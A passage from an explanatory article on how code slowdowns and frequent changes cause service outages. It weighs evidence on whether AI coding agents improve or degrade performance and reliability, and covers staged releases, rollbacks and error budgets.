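| 8 ms | 80% | 4 | 40 ms |
| 9.6 ms | 96% | 24 | 240 ms |

On a server that receives 100 requests a second, code that becomes 20% slower, from 8 to 9.6 milliseconds per request, makes users wait six times as long. At 10 milliseconds the server has no spare time and the queue never stops growing. At 10.5 it finishes about 95 requests a second, so after a minute nearly 290 are waiting and a new one takes about three seconds. Many programs give up by then and try again, which lengthens the queue. The service is then effectively down, even though the answers it returns are correct.

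Giving every request exactly the same work would halve the queues, and spreading requests over many servers, as real services do, also makes response time rise less steeply. In both cases, it still rises sharply as the servers approach full use. The founder of Google's reliability team writes in the company's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering that "a slowdown in a service equates to a loss of capacity". In the example, the server can handle up to 125 requests a second at 8 milliseconds each, but only 104 at 9.6. A majority agreed that "slow is the new down" in *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), a survey of reliability engineers by Catchpoint, which sells monitoring tools.

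Programs can also run out of memory. Suppose an agent adds a cache with no size limit, and each request stores 2 kilobytes in it. At 100 requests a second, the cache would grow to 120 megabytes in a ten-minute test, which nobody would notice, and to 17 gigabytes in a day. A server with 16 gigabytes of memory would crash before then.

Faults that appear only under load can stay hidden for months. On 13 November 2026 Microsoft's Outlook was down for most of the day, and its Teams service failed for businesses worldwide. According to Microsoft's initial report, as summarised in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), the company had released a fix in July for the gateway servers in front of its online services, and a bug in that fix made the servers lock up under a certain type of load. The fix had been running worldwide for more than three months before the outage.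 Microsoft says that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

### How agents could make services more reliable

Developers often introduce slowdowns. Qi and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chen and Shang in which 19.6% of commits to Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, and 67.4% of commits to RxJava, a Java library, made something significantly slower. Few projects test performance well enough to catch them. Of 111 Java projects that had performance tests, 48% had a single developer who wrote all of them, and only 16% used a proper benchmarking framework.

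Slowdowns add up if they are ignored. About 3,600 slowdowns of 0.005%, the smallest size that Meta's monitoring can detect, would raise the server's time from 8 milliseconds to 9.6. Investigating 1,000 slowdowns a week at 10 hours each would take 250 engineers working full time. With Meta's automated diagnosis, each investigation would take half an hour, and 13 engineers could do the work.

Meta's agents contribute more to fixing slowdowns than to detecting them. Meta traces most slowdowns to their cause with older techniques, such as matching the functions that became slower against recent pull requests.

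Agents can also reduce the work of checking a risky optimisation. Luu had one speed up a program that plays the board game Azul by splitting its calculations across several threads. Bugs in multithreaded programs are hard to reproduce because the timing differs on every run. Luu estimates that writing a tool by hand to replay a run exactly from its logs would have taken days to a week. An agent can build one in a loop, adding more logging whenever a replay differs from the original run. But the model chose an unsuitable threading method a couple of times, which Luu discovered only after reading about the subject for half an hour.

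Nobody has yet shown that this work reduces outages. Meta measures its savings in megawatts, and Google measures its savings in processor cores. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of its own incident reports, suggests that the benefit may be limited. Among the eight most common triggers of outages between 2010 and 2017, gradual loss of performance accounted for 5% and poor capacity management for another 5%. The true share is probably higher, because Google presumably counted slowdowns caused by new releases as release problems.

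### More changes, more chances to break something

A large increase in fixes is risky because changes cause most outages. In the same records, new versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and new configurations 31%. Google puts the share caused by changes to live systems at roughly 70%. If that holds and a company doubles its number of changes without making each one safer, it should expect about 1.7 times as many outages. To keep outages level, it would have to halve the chance that each change causes one.

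By this arithmetic, Honeycomb's 2.5-fold rise in merged pull requests should have roughly doubled its incidents, but they nearly tripled. Other things at the company may have changed too, but there is no sign in these figures that its code changes were becoming safer.

The 70% figure is old and comes from one very large company. In *Incidents*, an analysis of another company's records, changes triggered only about a third of the total damage. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 70% is a share of the number of incidents. If changes cause a third of the damage, doubling the number of changes would add about a third to the total.

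*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had an outage because of AI-written code. Even a low failure rate can produce a share that high when companies release many changes. About 0.3% of the optimisations that Google's *ECO* released needed a rollback. At that rate, a company that released 500 changes would have roughly a four in five chance of at least one rollback, and most large companies release far more than 500.

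Reviewers might catch more of the faults, but each has less time when more changes arrive. In open-source projects, owners often merge their own agent's fix within an hour without a comment. Google's experience is different. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, studied 3.52 million changes made at the company between April 2025 and April 2026, and compared AI-written with human-written C++:

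| Outcome | AI-written changes relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Comments that the author had to resolve before merging | 1.92× |
| All review comments | 1.39× |
| Time to merge | 1.19× |
| Failed builds | About 1.3× |
| Changes later undone | About 0.9× |

The AI-written changes took more work to review but were slightly less likely to be reverted. This is good evidence that strict review and automatic checks can keep the risk of each change down. The AI-written changes were also much larger (a median of 89 lines against 33), which probably explains part of the extra review work. If the number of changes doubles, more will be reverted in total even at the slightly lower rate.

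Optimisations can also make a system harder to maintain. A cache, for example, can return stale data, and the rest of the system comes to depend on it. If a system receives 100 requests a second and its cache answers 95 of them, the database handles only 5. When a restart empties the cache, the database receives all 100, twenty times its usual load. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes how a bug in YouTube's caching system took the site down worldwide for fifteen minutes in 2016.

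Nobody seems to have measured how the agents' caches affect maintenance, and there is little evidence on AI-written code in general. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which 22.7% of the problems that agents introduced, as flagged by automatic code checkers, were still in the latest version of the projects. It is hard to tell whether that is unusual without a figure for people's code. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey which concluded that agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which sells debugging software, paid for the survey.

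Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, argues that teams that slow down after an outage become more likely to have another. One reason is that a team that releases monthly puts hundreds of changes into each release, any of which could be the cause when something breaks, while a team that releases each change separately has only one to check.

### Do agents write slow code themselves?

Agents that optimise code also write new features and bug fixes, and if that code is slow, they create some of the work they later do. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which code written with Copilot was correct but often slower than code written by people, because of inefficient function calls, loops and algorithms. That study tested an early assistant, so it is of limited use for judging today's agents.

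Tran and colleagues have newer data from real use. Google's tools record which characters a model wrote as the code is written, so the researchers did not have to guess afterwards which code AI had written. They compared about 6,000 functions written mostly by AI with about 6,000 written mostly by people, matched by how heavily engineers had edited them, and measured each function's share of the processor time and memory its application used.

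Over the year, the processor use of the AI-heavy functions grew to 1.31 times its starting level, against 1.25 times for the human-written ones, a gap of about 5%. The gap in memory use was about 8%. The AI-written code had about twice as many loops and called the standard library much less often, even though Google's engineers have already tuned many library functions. It also copied data more often when it could have passed the original. Human reviewers didn't reliably catch these problems, and longer reviews or more rounds of review did not reduce the amount of inefficient code that got through.

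A 5% slowdown would raise the example server's mean response time from 40 to about 53 milliseconds. But AI may not have caused the whole gap. Engineers may use AI for different kinds of functions, and the data combine simple autocompletion from early 2025 with the agents of 2026 because the researchers could not separate the models.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether better instructions help. A model rewrote 50 functions known to contain such inefficiencies, first with an ordinary prompt and then with feedback naming the faults to avoid. The feedback cut warnings per function from 1.26 to 1.12. It also raised an efficiency score from 0.29 to 0.39, which they present as a 31% improvement. But a score of 0.5 means as efficient as the original function, so even the improved versions were less efficient than the originals on average.

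Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, tested four recent models on bug fixes in Python. They used tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench-Live. Each task comes with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The researchers repeated that test many times for each correct fix and counted the instructions that the processor executed. On the 211 tasks that all four models solved, their fixes compared with the developers' as follows:

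| Model | Bugs fixed | Instructions relative to the developer's fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 | 82.0% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.4% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 83.2% | 100.7% |

The typical fix by a model was therefore about as fast as a person's. The models that fixed the most bugs did not write the fastest fixes.

This result covers only some causes of slow software. The researchers excluded 206 tasks whose tests used a disk or network, because those timings vary too much. The slowdown from a fix that sends an extra database query for every row of a table would not have shown up. The tests also use small inputs, which hide poor algorithms.

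The averages also hide a few large differences. One task comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Its developers had cut the package's load time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds by no longer using a slow component to compare version numbers. In the process they removed code that looked unnecessary, and no test covered what it did. Comparing version "0.12dev" with "0.12.2" then caused an error.

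A human-written optimisation had caused the bug. The developers fixed it by restoring the deleted code, and DeepSeek did the same. GPT and Qwen undid the optimisation by going back to the slow component, and their fixes took 9.15 seconds in the repeated test, against 3.97 seconds for the developers' fix. Claude used the slow component only when the fast method failed, and its fix took 5.49 seconds. All the fixes passed the test.

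### Catching a bad change after merging

A staged release limits the damage from the faults that reviewers and tests miss. It typically works like this:

1. The company gives the new version to a small share of its users, such as 1%.
2. Monitoring software compares errors, response times and memory use with those of the old version, which is still serving everyone else.
3. If the new version does no worse, the company gives it to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, with a pause at each stage.
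4. If it does worse by more than a set margin, the system restores the old version automatically.

Suppose a change contains a fault that makes 2% of requests fail. On a service with 100 requests a second, releasing the change to all traffic for an hour would cause 7,200 failures, but releasing it to 1% of traffic would cause only 72. Those 72 would still stand out from a normal error rate of 0.1%, which would produce about 4 failures. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would probably not appear in the first hour of the 1% release.

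Optimisations can go wrong in ways that a staged release doesn't catch. Microsoft's gateway fault appeared only under a particular load, and a memory leak may take days to show. A program that returns wrong answers faster will look improved if monitoring covers only error rates and response times. Many merged fixes by agents changed behaviour on inputs that their tests did not cover, and finding most of these changes would require comparing the old and new outputs.

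Performance tests before release can catch some load faults if the load is realistic and the database is about as large as the real one. Timing one request at a time would show the server's work rising from 8 to 9.6 milliseconds, which looks tolerable, but at 100 requests a second the response time would rise from 40 to 240 milliseconds. Qi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jangali and colleagues, who generated performance tests automatically and found that the tests often had too small a workload or gave unstable results. It is therefore unwise to accept an agent's performance tests without checking them.

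Rolling back an optimisation can cause an outage too. Suppose the company speeds up its server from 8 to 4 milliseconds per request, and over the next year traffic grows from 100 to 150 requests a second. The server handles this traffic with a mean response time of 10 milliseconds. Then someone finds a serious bug in the optimisation and restores the old version, which can handle only 125 requests a second. The queue grows by 25 requests every second until the service fails. The company would need to add a second server before rolling back. The same problem arises if it removes servers as soon as an optimisation makes them unnecessary and later has to roll back.

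Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, among other things, in response to an increase in code changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Anthropic's engineers, who merged more than 200 changes a day during the claude.ai sprint, relied on feature flags and early releases to employees.

### When an optimisation is not worth the risk

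The value of a faster function depends on how busy the system is. If the example server spends 9.6 milliseconds on each request, cutting 0.2 milliseconds reduces the mean response time from 240 to about 157 milliseconds. If it spends 4 milliseconds on each request, the same cut saves only about half a millisecond, which no user would notice. If both cuts carry the same risk of a mistake, only the first is clearly worth making.

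A team can also compare an optimisation's savings with the expected cost of an incident. Suppose a change saves £2,000 a year in server costs and has a 0.3% chance of causing an incident that costs £1 million. The expected loss is £3,000, so the team would lose money on average in the first year. The change might save money over several years, but only if the code stays in use and the optimisation costs little to maintain. If an incident would cost only £10,000, the expected loss falls to £30 and the change is easy to justify.

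Google's teams decide whether to release a change partly by using an error budget, the amount of failure a service may have before it misses its target. A service that aims to work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Teams use this allowance for releases and experiments. A team that has used 40 minutes by the middle of the month should postpone a small optimisation, but could try it if it had used none.

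Luu describes how engineers often passed up a 2% gain because it would take days to verify. By Luu's estimate, agents have cut the human time needed for that by a factor of 1,000 or more in many cases, so many small gains that used to take too much time may now be worthwhile. But agents don't make incidents less harmful, and their checks can be wrong, as Luu's regex engine showed. It therefore makes sense to try these small gains first where a mistake does little harm and is easy to see, such as in code that resizes thumbnails. In code that checks permissions or takes payments, a 2% gain is rarely worth even a small risk of a wrong answer.
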